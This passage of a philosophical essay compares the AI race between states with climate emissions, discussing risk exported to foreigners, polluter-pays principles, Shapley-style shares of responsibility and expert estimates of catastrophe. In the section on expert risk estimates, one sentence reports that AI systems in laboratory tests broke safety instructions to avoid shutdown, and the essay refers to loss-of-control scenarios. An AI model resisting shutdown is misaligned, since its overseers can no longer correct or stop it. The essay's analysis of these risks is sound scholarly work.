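This is the state's share of the benefits divided by its share of the people in danger. For different shares of the benefits, the ratio comes out as follows:

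| Share of the benefits that stays at home | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 12 | 2.9 |
| 75% | 18 | 4.4 |

If Americans kept a quarter of the benefits, roughly their share of the world economy, a self-interested United States would accept six times as much risk as an impartial one. If they kept half, it would accept about 23 times as much risk as people outside the United States would accept for themselves. A state therefore exports more risk to foreigners the more its share of the benefits exceeds its share of the danger.

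China has about 17% of the world's people, so its limit would rise above the impartial one only if it kept more than 17% of the benefits. Below that share, a self-interested China would be more careful than an impartial state. India is probably in this position already, since it has about 18% of the world's people and few frontier AI companies.

The size of the harm abroad also matters. Adding one percentage point of risk to 8.2 billion lives means 82 million expected deaths. This is an average over the possibilities, since in reality either almost everybody would die or nobody would. About 3.4 million of the expected deaths would be Americans, so 96% are outside the United States. About 14 million would be Chinese, so 83% are outside China.

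Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, does the same calculation for a one-in-a-million chance that a new model kills everyone, and gets 8,000 expected deaths. He is wary of relying on this result because decision theorists have long disagreed about whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. That worry is much less serious at one percentage point, a size of risk that people routinely deal with in medicine.

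Climate policy already requires governments to choose whether to count harm to foreigners. The social cost of carbon is the damage, in money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, and a government can use either a global figure or one that covers only damage to its own country. In *Climate Justice in Theory and Practice*, Sunstein argues for the global figure because a nation that harms another should take that harm into account. He adds that all nations would lose if each used its domestic figure.

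If the United States counted only domestic harm, it would ignore about 70% of the dollar damage from its emissions since 1990, by Stanford's estimate, and 96% of the deaths from a loss of control of AI. The comparison is rough because one figure measures dollars and the other lives. Still, it is hard to argue from these figures that AI racers differ from emitters because racers endanger themselves. Emitters do too, and on these figures the United States bears a larger share of its own climate damage than it would of an AI catastrophe.

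### How concentrated the gains are

Nobody has a good estimate of how the benefits of the AI race will be divided. There are reasons to think they could be either more or less concentrated than the location of the AI companies suggests.

The racers partly want an advantage over each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If the United States gains power over China, China loses roughly as much, so the gain counts towards $B_{\text{home}}$ but largely cancels out of $B_{\text{world}}$. The home share of the benefits could then exceed 100%. The more of the benefit that comes from an advantage over rivals, the more risk a racer will accept that an impartial state would not. Roussel and colleagues similarly find that states have more reason to pause when winning brings less of an advantage.

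On the other hand, Sunstein points out that a given sum of money is worth much more to a poor person than to a rich one. The same should be true of many services. A medical chatbot may matter more in a village with no doctor than in Boston. If we measured the benefits of AI by how much they improve people's lives, they would probably look more evenly spread than company profits do.

The case for racing is strongest if AI's main benefit is protection from other global disasters. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% chance that AI causes human extinction, because AI might save humanity from other threats. Everyone gains about equally from avoiding extinction, so the two limits would be the same, and a state that built AI only for this purpose would not be exporting risk. But this purpose explains building AI much better than it explains rushing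 to build it before China does.

Häggström also warns against applying a figure like Aaronson's to one AI release at a time. If developers accepted a 2% extinction risk for each release, and each one really carried that risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. The limits in the model should therefore apply to the race as a whole.

The race may even leave the racing countries' own citizens worse off. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even small risks of extinction. If that is even roughly right, $d$ is so large that both limits are low, and a race that added a percentage point of risk might fail even the selfish test.

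A race could still go ahead in those circumstances, because the people who decide on it are a much smaller group than the citizens. If a company's owners would receive much of the profit, their limit is far higher than the country's, for the same reason that the country's can be higher than the world's. An American with no stake in the company is then in much the same position as a foreigner.

### The driver and his passengers

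Häggström imagines a taxi driver, with a family in the back seat, who wants to jump a drawbridge that has started to rise. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, and it would make no difference to them that the driver was risking his own life too.

Now suppose the driver will get $50,000 if he arrives on time, and his passengers will get nothing. He might think the jump is worth the risk, but his willingness to take it is good evidence only that the gamble suits him. Having the pilot on board reassures us because he and his passengers want much the same thing, to land safely. We would trust a pilot less if he got a large bonus for arriving early.

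Sharing a danger doesn't excuse imposing it on others. *Victim Fault and Victim Strict Responsibility in Anglo-American Tort Law* suggests that judges and juries could even treat an unreasonable risk to others as a more serious fault than an unreasonable risk to oneself. Applied to AI, this would mean that a state's recklessness with its own people doesn't reduce its fault towards foreigners.

Racers can make a better defence from reciprocity. Drivers put one another at risk, but each also gets to drive, so none has much of a complaint about ordinary careful driving. Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) sets out a view of accident law in which liability depends on how much risk the parties impose on each other and whether either has an excuse. A reviewer in the online law journal Jotwell suggests that condemning people so often for imposing risks may be too strict if the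 risks are reciprocal and the benefits widely shared.

The United States and China endanger each other, which weakens either country's complaint against the other. But a country can also share the danger without imposing it. Kenyans, for example, would die if an American company lost control of its AI, but Kenya has no frontier models that could endanger Americans. It is also unclear whether Kenyans will get much of the benefit from AI.

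A related principle comes from Gregory Keating's book *Reasonableness and Risk*, which Steel discusses. It requires what Keating calls "the proportional alignment of burden and benefit". Keating uses it to explain why someone who has done nothing wrong may still have to compensate the people his activity injures. The principle fits the model well, because when a state's share of the benefits equals its share of the danger, the two are in proportion and the ratio in the table is 1.

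### Voters and foreigners

Haines's point about shared institutions seems to give foreigners a stronger complaint than Americans, who can at least vote on the race. But voting has so far given Americans little influence over it, and Chinese citizens can't vote their government out. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the finding. Häggström argued in 2025 that democratic approval would require elections with campaigns centred on AI risk and voters well informed about it, and that no such election had taken place.

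Voting is not consent to a risk either, since the losing side has to live with the result, but it gives a government a reason to consider voters' interests. A president who endangered Americans for no benefit to them could lose the next election, but would face no such penalty for doing the same to Kenyans. Even well-meaning officials therefore have an incentive to count $N$ people instead of $M$.

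Most American voters tell pollsters they want caution on AI. If that caution becomes policy, it may for now protect Kenyans too, though unintentionally. But the more Americans gain from AI, the more risk they will have reason to accept, and Kenyans will have no such reason unless they also gain.

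## Causal responsibility for harm abroad

To apply the polluter pays principle, we need to know how much of the harm each party caused. Scientists can now estimate this for emissions, though with wide margins of error. Nobody seems to have such estimates for the AI race, and it isn't obvious what they should measure.

### The polluter pays argument

Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), starts from a rule that parents everywhere teach their children, to clean up their own mess. People who make a mess usually get something out of it. If someone else has to clean it up, they have gained at that person's expense without asking. Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

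1. A party that imposes costs on others without their consent, and keeps the benefits, takes an unfair advantage of them.
2. Those others may demand that it bear extra burdens in future, at least as large as the advantage it took.
3. Industrialised countries imposed costs on everyone by damaging the atmosphere, and kept most of the benefits.
4. So industrialised countries must bear extra burdens in dealing with the damage.

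The second premise is Shue's first principle of equity, which aims to restore an equality that one side has upset. Shue distinguishes it from the weaker polluter pays principle that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 1974. That rule required prices to include the cost of pollution from then on, so a power company that followed it would owe nothing for its past pollution.

Rich countries sometimes reply that poor countries gained from industrialisation too, for example through new medicines. Shue answers that poor countries had to buy most of these things, often by going into debt. Those payments covered the medicines, but nobody has paid for the damage to the atmosphere. Shue also answers the objections that early emitters didn't know about the harm and that many of them are dead. These objections matter mainly for historical debt.

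Shue doesn't discuss AI, but the reply about purchases partly applies to it. A hospital in Nairobi that pays for an American model is buying a service, and its fee doesn't compensate Kenyans for the danger of the next model. But some developers give models away, and the people who use those models get a benefit they didn't pay for.

Shue measures what polluters owe by the advantage they took, while Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, measures it by the harm they caused. In a 2005 paper, Caney distinguished two versions of this principle. In the first, each polluter pays for the effects of its own pollution. In the second, polluters who caused a harm together pay in proportion to their emissions. The second version suits climate change better, because nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular polluter.

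Someone still has to work out how much harm the emissions did, and Caney takes seriously the objection that this is next to impossible. In 2001 the IPCC expected the sea to rise by 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. Some damage would also happen without the emissions. One forecast for Bangladesh had the sea rising by nearly two metres, with only 70 centimetres due to human-caused climate change, so we would need to know how much damage 70 centimetres would have done alone.

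Caney replies that a principle can be correct even if it is hard to apply, and that the science was improving. He adds that other principles need some of the same knowledge. We can decide that the rich should pay for a sea wall without studying who caused the flood, but we can't prevent more floods without knowing what causes them. Likewise, regardless of who pays, a government that wants to reduce the chance of loss of control of AI has to know whether the danger comes mainly from training larger models, releasing them widely or testing them too little.

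Caney accepts that the polluter pays principle does not assign all the costs of climate change. He calls the unassigned part "the Remainder". It covers the emissions of earlier generations, climate change with natural causes, and emissions that poor people can't reasonably avoid. He thinks the wealthy should pay for it, and that those whose wealth came from endangering the climate should pay more.

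### A person, a firm or a state

In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) examines moral principles that might forbid driving a car with terrible fuel consumption on a Sunday afternoon just for fun, and finds none that is defensible. He argues that the principle that we shouldn't harm others doesn't forbid the drive, because climate change would be just as bad if the driver had stayed at home. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks governments should act on climate change, but his argument is about what individuals must do.

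*Climate change and individual responsibility* (Blog of the APA, 2016) describes a strict test of causation that makes it hard to blame individuals for climate harm. Under this test, my emissions are responsible for a flood that injures someone in thirty-five years only if they are both necessary and sufficient for the injury, and they are neither. Requiring sufficiency seems too strict, since a lit match isn't sufficient to burn down a house without oxygen and something flammable. The more serious problem is that my emissions aren't necessary, because the flood would have happened without them.

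Utilitarian critics such as the philosopher John Broome reply that small emissions still do harm on average. *Quantifying climate loss and damage consistent with a social cost of carbon* (Burke, Zahid and colleagues, 2026) estimates that taking one long-haul flight a year for a decade leads to about $25,000 of damage by 2100 (range $6,000 to $77,000). Spread evenly over everyone alive, this is about three millionths of a dollar each, which nobody would notice. But losses too small to notice still add up to a large harm, as when a bank clerk steals $100,000 by taking a hundredth of a cent from each of a billion accounts.

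Nefsky argues in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* that the appeal to expected harm faces a dilemma. If the expected harm from ordinary emissions is too small to matter, we have no duty to cut them. If it is large enough to matter, the appeal seems to forbid far too much of ordinary life.

Most of this difficulty disappears when the polluter is a large state. The climate would be different without American emissions. An engineer at an AI company, as one of thousands of employees, might fairly use the Sunday driver's defence that one person's contribution makes no difference. The United States and China can't, because they have nearly all of the computing power used to train frontier models. Their better defence is that if one of them stopped, the other would continue.

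It is also often unclear who emissions should be attributed to. Suppose an American company extracts oil, a Chinese factory burns it to make a toy, and a German family buys the toy. We could attribute the emissions to the oil company, to China or to Germany. Each choice is defensible, but if we added all three together, we would count the same emissions three times.

### Removing one emitter from the model

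Lawyers often ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, apply this but-for test to emissions. They simulate the climate once with all the emissions in the historical record and again with one emitter's removed. They then get from emissions to money in three steps:

1. A simple climate model gives the global temperature in each case. The difference between the two is the warming due to the missing emitter.
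2. Larger climate models show how much each region warms when the world warms by one degree, so the researchers can convert the global difference into local ones.
3. Past records of temperature and economic growth show how much heat has cost regions with different climates. From these, the researchers estimate how much richer each region would have been without the emitter.

Each step is uncertain, so they repeat the calculation thousands of times with different plausible values and report a range.

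In 2022 the same two researchers applied this approach to 174 countries. They found that American and Chinese emissions from 1990 to 2014 had each caused more than $1.8 trillion of losses around the world, about a sixth of the total. Emissions from these two countries, Russia, Brazil and India had together caused $6 trillion of losses. American emissions had typically reduced income per person by 1–2% in South America, Africa, and South and Southeast Asia, while raising it in cold countries such as Canada and Russia. The researchers reasonably didn't subtract the gains from the losses, since gains to Canadians don't compensate Indians for their losses.

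The study counted only effects that stood out clearly from the uncertainty, and fewer than a third of the emitting countries had any. Pakistan emitted 35 million tonnes of carbon a year and Bolivia 32 million, yet the study could link Pakistan to $130 billion of losses and Bolivia to none. Bolivia's emissions presumably did almost as much harm. A country can be responsible for harm that a model cannot detect. Otherwise, many countries like Bolivia could together do great damage without any of them being responsible.

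The 2025 study removes the emissions of fossil fuel companies instead of countries, including emissions from burning the fuel the companies sold. It finds that extreme heat due to 111 companies cost the world economy $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020 (90% range: $12 trillion to $49 trillion). Chevron accounts for $1.98 trillion ($0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion). Estimates for single events are less certain. Chevron's emissions probably made the 2010 heatwave in Russia $2.8 billion more costly, but the range runs from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion.

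Burke and colleagues produced Stanford's estimate that American emissions since 1990 have caused more than $10 trillion in damage. They put the damage in India at $500 billion, with a range from $180 billion to $1.3 trillion. China has caused the second most damage after the United States, at $9 trillion worldwide, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *US Has Caused $10Tn Worth Of Climate Damage Since 1990, Research Finds*.

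Burke, Zahid and colleagues' 2023 draft, *Quantifying Climate Change Loss and Damage*, had put the American total at only about $2 trillion. The Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Study links past emissions to trillions in future economic damages* explains that the estimates rose because the final version includes more of the delayed effects of a hot year on the economy. Including these effects also makes the gains in cold countries small and uncertain, and shows that the United States has hurt itself badly. So we can be confident that large emitters have done great harm abroad, but much less confident about the amount.

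A producer's emissions can make a heatwave thousands of times more likely yet account for very little of its chance today. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) examines 213 heatwaves and 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement. It reports that even the smallest producer's emissions made 16 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely. This is possible because the comparison is with the climate before industrialisation, when some of these heatwaves had almost no chance of happening. Suppose the yearly chance of a heatwave was then one in 100 billion and is now one in 100. A producer responsible for a ten-thousandth of today's chance has multiplied the original chance by 100,000.

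Responsibility for AI risk can be misjudged in the same way. If a catastrophe would be almost impossible without the race, nearly everyone who contributes to the race will have multiplied the risk enormously. The number of percentage points each of them added is more informative.

Estimating damage also doesn't settle who must pay for it. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers behind the $10 trillion figure regard compensation as a moral and legal question.

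### Why AI risk is harder to divide

A frontier AI model depends on researchers, the companies that design and make its chips, investors, customers whose fees help pay for the next model, and governments that provide subsidies and permissive rules. In principle, we could estimate how much each contributes to the risk as Callahan and Mankin did for oil companies, by removing one at a time and calculating how much the risk falls. But we would need a model of how the risk arises that had been tested against past cases, and there has been no loss of control on the relevant scale.

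AI risk also has no good equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide. Regulators and researchers can measure computation, but nobody has shown that training a model with twice as much makes it twice as dangerous, and developers also use computation to test their models for safety.

Harm from AI might be easier to trace than harm from emissions. Nobody can tell whose carbon dioxide warmed a particular field, but after a cyberattack investigators might well find out which model the attackers used. A loss of control would probably also start with a particular system, though there might be no survivors to investigate it. The company that built the system would then be an obvious cause, but that would not settle how much responsibility belongs to its government, or to the rival that pressured it to hurry.

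The biggest difference is in how contributions combine. Burke and colleagues find that the effect of one country cutting its emissions is largely independent of what other countries emit. This is because warming rises roughly in proportion to total emissions, and even American emissions since 1990 are a modest part of that total. The effects of removing each country's emissions in turn therefore add up to roughly the effect of removing them all.

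Emissions are independent in this way only once somebody has burned the fuel. Callahan and Mankin hold the global oil trade constant, so nobody else sells more oil when they remove Chevron. In reality, other companies would probably have replaced some of Chevron's oil. Their results show what Chevron's emissions did, but the company's existence probably made a smaller difference.

The equivalent effect in an AI race could be much larger. If one developer stops, another may build a similar system a few months later. Since the best American and Chinese models are so close, removing either country might not change much.

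### Two states and a 10% risk

To take made-up numbers, suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% if two states race, 8% if only one does, and 0% if neither does. How much of the risk is each state responsible for?

Write $R_{AB}$ for the risk if states A and B both race, $R_A$ and $R_B$ for the risk if only one does, and $R_0$ for the risk if neither does. On the but-for test, we remove A and see how far the risk falls:

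$$R_{AB} - R_B = 10 - 8 = 2.$$

A and B are each responsible for 2 percentage points of the risk. Nobody is responsible for the remaining 6 points, even though there would be no risk if neither state raced.

Another method is to imagine the states joining the race one after the other. Whoever joins first adds 8 points, and whoever joins second adds 2. If we average over both orders, A's share is

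$$\tfrac{1}{2}(R_A - R_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(R_{AB} - R_B) = \tfrac{1}{2}(8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2) = 5.$$

B's share is also 5, so the shares add up to 10. Economists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide shared costs.

The two methods respond very differently to the facts about the race:

| How the risks combine | Risk if one state races | Risk if both race | But-for share of each | Averaged share of each |
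|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each largely duplicates the other's risk | 8 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| The risks simply add up, as with emissions | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Either state can fully replace the other | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| The danger comes mainly from competing | 1 | 10 | 9 | 5 |

When each party's risk simply adds to the others', the methods give the same answer, so climate researchers rarely have to choose between them. On the but-for test, if either state can fully replace the other, neither is responsible for any of the risk. If the danger comes mainly from the hurry that competition creates, the same test makes each state responsible for 9 points, and the shares add up to more than the whole risk. The averaged share is 5 points in every row because the two states are alike, so it does not measure how much a state would reduce the risk by stopping.

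People who disagree about the AI race often disagree about which row describes our situation. Those who think advanced AI is dangerous whoever builds it will expect something like the first or third row, while those who think a single unhurried developer could build it safely will expect the last, where stopping is most useful.

### Blame and cost sharing

If two drivers race each other down a public road and one of them hits a pedestrian, most of us would blame both. The second driver's guilt doesn't halve the first's, because blame isn't a fixed amount that the guilty have to divide up.

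Blame seems to depend more on what a state could have prevented. If China will race whatever the United States does, the United States can remove only 2 points of risk by stopping, so it seems less blameworthy than a state that could have removed all 10. That favours the but-for test, as long as we apply it to everything a state could have done.

Besides stopping alone, a state can offer to stop if its rival does. Suppose the United States made such an offer, with inspections that both sides could trust, and China refused. If both then kept racing, the risk would stay at 10% when it could have been zero, so China's refusal would make it responsible for a difference of 10 percentage points, even though its own racing adds only 2. The same would be true of the United States if it refused a Chinese offer. A state that never tries to reach an agreement can hardly defend itself by saying that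 it could only have removed 2 points.

When states share a cost, however, their shares have to add up to the whole. Suppose the two states must fund a $10 billion programme to make AI safer, and each pays in proportion to the risk it is responsible for. Under the but-for test, each would pay $2 billion, leaving $6 billion unpaid. Under the averaged shares, each would pay $5 billion, which seems clearly better. The unpaid $6 billion is a bit like Caney's Remainder, but Caney passes that on to the wealthy partly because some polluters are dead or poor, whereas both states here still exist, are rich and can easily be identified.

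Dividing the cost by the real order in which the states joined, as someone might suggest, would give a discount to a state that joined a race it already knew to be dangerous. The state that started the race would pay $8 billion and the other $2 billion. It would also be hard to agree on when the race began.

Averaging has its own problems, because the shares depend on how we count the participants. Suppose state A has two AI companies, either of which could keep it in the race alone, and we count these companies and state B as three participants. The risk is still 8% if one country is in the race and 10% if both are. Averaging over all six orders gives each company 3 percentage points and B 4. Counting A's companies separately therefore raises A's total share from 5 points to 6. On the but-for test, each company's share is zero, because the other would keep A in the race.

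For the race between states, it makes sense to count each state once. A government can restrain all of its companies together, so it can't use the excuse available to each company. We can separately divide A's 5 points among its companies.

Suppliers are a harder case. Suppose only one company, based in a third country, can make a machine that both states need to train frontier models. Without the machine there would be no risk, so on the but-for test the company is responsible for all 10 points. Averaging gives it 6 points and each of the racing states 2. Neither result is a sensible measure of blame. The company might sell the same machines for making phones and hospital scanners, and it doesn't decide how carefully anyone trains a model. A power station may be just as necessary, but few people would blame its operator for the race.

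Someone isn't the polluter just because the harm wouldn't have happened without them. We also have to ask who controlled the dangerous activity, what they knew and whether they had a reasonable alternative. Racing states are better candidates for the polluter than most of their suppliers because they can set the rules for developers and negotiate with each other.

### Speeding up a rival, or being replaced by one

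So far the example has assumed that one state's decision doesn't affect the other's. In a race it probably does, since each state races partly because the other is racing. Suppose that if A stopped, there would be a chance $q$ that B stopped too. The risk without A would then be $8(1-q)$ on average, so A is responsible for

$$10 - 8(1-q) = 2 + 8q$$

percentage points. If $q$ is one half, this is 6 points. If B races only because A does, $q$ is 1 and A is responsible for all 10.

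The same may hold for B, so each state could be responsible for 6 points of a 10-point risk. The shares can add up to more than 10 points because either state could remove some of the same danger. A's provocation doesn't excuse B, just as the first driver's challenge doesn't excuse the second.

Emissions can have a similar effect, since a country that refuses to cut its emissions gives others a reason to refuse too. But one country's coal plants don't usually make another's more dangerous. In an AI race, a new model from one country may lead developers in the other to shorten their safety tests, so that the other country's systems become more dangerous as well as more numerous.

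If A stopped, the risk from B might increase, because A's engineers, chips and customers could move to B and help it go faster. If this raised the risk from B alone from 8% to 10%, the total risk would be the same as if both raced, so A's stopping would achieve nothing. If B were also more reckless than A, the risk might rise to 11%, and A could claim that it was reducing the risk by racing. Whether this could justify racing depends on what A may ethically do out of fear of a rival. The causal claim needs evidence that B would take over A's work and that A's racing isn't part of the reason B is in a hurry.

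Replacement is also a problem for the first premise's narrow notion of harm, which counts a state as harming people only if it makes them clearly worse off. If A and B would each completely replace the other, neither makes anyone worse off by racing. Under this notion, then, neither state harms anyone, even though together they expose the whole world to a 10% risk of catastrophe.

A state can be responsible for a harm that would have happened without it. Suppose two men each put enough poison in a village well to kill everyone who drinks from it. Both have poisoned the well, even though neither makes the villagers worse off than they would have been without him. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference alone. For the AI race, this means comparing a world where both states race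 with one where neither does. Other countries are worse off in the first if the added danger outweighs what they gain from faster progress. They then have a complaint against both states, and neither state can answer it by saying that the other would have raced anyway.

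## Risks that have not yet become harms

Emissions have already done trillions of dollars of damage, and people now argue mainly about the exact amount and who should pay. AI has caused no comparable damage, and humans may never lose control of it. Anyone who compares the AI race with emissions therefore needs evidence that the danger from AI is serious, and a reason to think that a state can wrong foreigners by exposing them to a danger that never materialises.

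### How large experts think the risk is

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so the median isn't a measurement of the risk in the way that a sea-level record is a measurement of the sea. But it shows that a typical researcher in the field didn't consider the chance negligible.

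Kauk asked 241 language models the same question. Their estimates were much closer together, with a median of 10%. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, and warns that their agreement may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. An official in a country with few AI experts could easily get that false impression by asking a chatbot.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains newer forecasts, which the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collected in May and June 2026. They concern a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

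| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. If the race moved the world from slow to rapid progress, it would add about 8 percentage points to the risk by 2100. The race probably speeds up progress by less than that, since AI would keep improving without it. But racing could also increase the danger without speeding up progress much, for example if developers cut their safety tests.

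*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 on risks that included the race itself. The survey ran over three rounds so that the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, those who rated the race gave a 16.6% chance that competition between developers or states would cause a catastrophe within five years (95% confidence interval: 12.0% to 21.6%). A "catastrophe" here could be a million deaths or just $100 billion of losses, so the estimate is less alarming than it sounds beside the others. American emissions since 1990 have caused about a hundred times that financial loss.

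The estimate fell to about 7% when the experts assumed that governments and organisations would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. If the experts are right, much of the danger comes from skipping fairly cheap precautions and is therefore harder to excuse.

Official assessors have been more reluctant to give a number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the evidence is still too limited to tell whether today's capabilities will grow into a risk of loss of control. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel adds that governments may not have good evidence for a decision until it is too late to make it.

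Answers also depend heavily on the question. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing about AI worried them most (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that surveys asking for probabilities hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. AI Impacts, however, points out in its *FAQ* on the 2023 survey that four differently worded questions produced similar answers, with medians of 5% or 10%.

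These results are compatible. A homeowner may think her house has a 5% chance of flooding and still worry most about her mortgage. But a critic of the race can't claim that extinction was most AI researchers' main concern in 2024.

### If the sceptics are right

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that a rogue superintelligence is extremely unlikely to kill everyone. When one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment. AI doesn't currently compete with us for resources, because people supply its electricity and chips and build its data centres. A superintelligent system would need a fully automated economy before it could do without us, and people would have a chance to intervene at each major step towards one.

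These checkpoints only help if somebody stops at them, and a race gives each state a reason not to. The argument is also mainly about extinction, but an AI system that couldn't keep running without humans might still do enormous damage. Richards and colleagues accept that flawed or misused AI could kill millions.

They also compare the worry about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which any chance of infinite punishment, however small, outweighs everything else. This objection, like Häggström's worry about tiny probabilities, is much weaker if the chance of extinction is a few per cent.

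Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and some papers that tied the danger to AI becoming conscious. This criticism of those papers is fair, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe. They also searched for papers in September 2024, so their review doesn't cover later experiments with AI agents.

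*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) argues that headlines about extinction draw attention away from how fairly societies share AI's risks and benefits. It also argues that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead the ethical debate. Such a conflict could lead them to play down the risk as well as exaggerate it, and a vice president at Google co-wrote the sceptical essay by Richards and colleagues.

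Jecker and colleagues still want people to take extinction seriously alongside other problems. Their complaint, like Jones's, applies best to writers who overlook which countries cause a danger. McLaughlin (2024) observes in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice* that writers on existential risk often avoid assigning blame, while historical blame is a main topic in climate justice. But someone who asks which states are endangering whom is already asking about injustice.

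If the sceptics are right, though, and loss of control is too unlikely to matter, then racing states are not endangering everyone on Earth in that way, and the estimates of expected deaths are irrelevant. A narrower version of the analogy would still hold, based on harms that AI systems do abroad now or soon will. The United Nations panel reports that current models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Their safeguards also may not suit local conditions. For example, a scam in East Africa might use a local language and a mobile money service. A developer hurrying to beat a rival will probably test its filters in English first, which gets the new model to Americans sooner but leaves Ugandans who use it less protected.

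A company that gives foreigners less protection than people at home is closer to the asbestos trade than to emissions. Researchers could measure the harm, as they do for emissions, but it is much smaller than a catastrophe, and developers could prevent a lot of it without leaving the race. This version of the analogy therefore supports a duty to make AI safer for foreigners better than it supports a duty to stop racing. Sceptics who expect criminals to use AI for mass murder would have to accept a stronger version of the analogy.

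### The driver who misses

Even if the danger is real, the racing states might be lucky and harm no one. Philosophers call exposing someone to a chance of harm "risk imposition", whether or not the harm occurs, and they disagree about what makes it wrong. For example, does a man wrong a child playing at the kerb if he drives past at 100 kilometres an hour, misses her by a metre, and she never finds out?

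Perhaps the risk itself harmed the child, a view the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein has defended. People have an interest in being safe, and parents pay for smoke alarms even though most will never have a fire. For a second or two, the driver made the child less safe. But it is hard to see how this made her life go any worse. If he had hit her and broken her leg, few of us would count the danger she was in a moment earlier as a second harm on top of the broken leg.

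It is also unclear what the risk was. Given his exact speed and steering, perhaps the driver was never going to hit her. Häggström gives a similar example. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them found this very unlikely, but they ended their report by recommending further work. The test went ahead, and we now know that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited.

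The morally relevant risk seems to be the risk given the evidence that people had or should have gathered. The Trinity nuclear test could not have ignited the atmosphere, but a farmer in India could reasonably have objected that Americans were gambling with his life on an unfinished calculation. Similarly, we may learn one day that today's AI systems could never have escaped human control, but this wouldn't show that their developers had been careful.

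The philosopher John Oberdiek argues instead that imposing a risk takes away people's safe options. While the driver was passing, the child could no longer play safely at the kerb. Similarly, someone who hides traps in a field leaves you fewer safe paths, even if you happen to walk around the traps. This view doesn't require the child to have suffered an invisible injury, but losing the safe use of one spot for two seconds seems too small a loss to explain why the driver's conduct was so bad.

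AI risk would take away far more safe options than the risk of traffic or floods. A family may be able to move to a quieter road, and a farmer can sometimes leave a flood plain, but nobody can move out of reach of AI systems that might act anywhere, and the danger could last for decades. If imposing risk is wrong because it removes safe options, the AI race may be worse than most other ways of endangering people, even if the catastrophe never happens.

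The simplest view is that risk matters only because of the harm it may bring. On the better version of this view, the driver acted wrongly because he took a substantial chance of killing someone for no good reason. He should have slowed down and we may blame him, but he owes the child no compensation because she has lost nothing. A cruder version implies that he did nothing wrong because he missed, which can't be right, since he would have driven the same way if the child had been standing a metre closer.

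This seems to be the best explanation of why speeding is wrong, but it may leave something out. If the child's parents had seen the car, they would have been angry on her behalf as well as about the broken traffic rule, and an apology to them would have seemed appropriate.

For the AI race, all of these views except the crude version support the rule that a state may not seriously endanger foreigners to enrich its citizens. They differ about what the racing states would owe if the race ended well. If risk is itself a harm or a loss of safe options, the states might owe foreigners compensation for the years of danger, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest. If only the possible harm matters, the states should have taken more care but would have no loss to compensate for.

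The example also helps with the dispute over how large the risk is. A driver in thick fog can't assume the road is empty just because nobody has shown him there are children on it. He should slow down until he can see. Häggström similarly thinks AI developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He puts the current risk of extinction well into double-digit percentages, but someone with a much lower estimate could agree that developers should have to provide the evidence.

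### Emissions as risks to particular people

Emissions also impose risks on particular people. The extra heat that Grover-Kopec and colleagues project for Niger around 2050 would add about 1 in 1,700 to an average person's risk of death there each year, though nobody can say who will die from it. A farmer in Niger may live to ninety without suffering serious harm from the heat, and her complaint against the high emitters would then be much like the child's against the driver.

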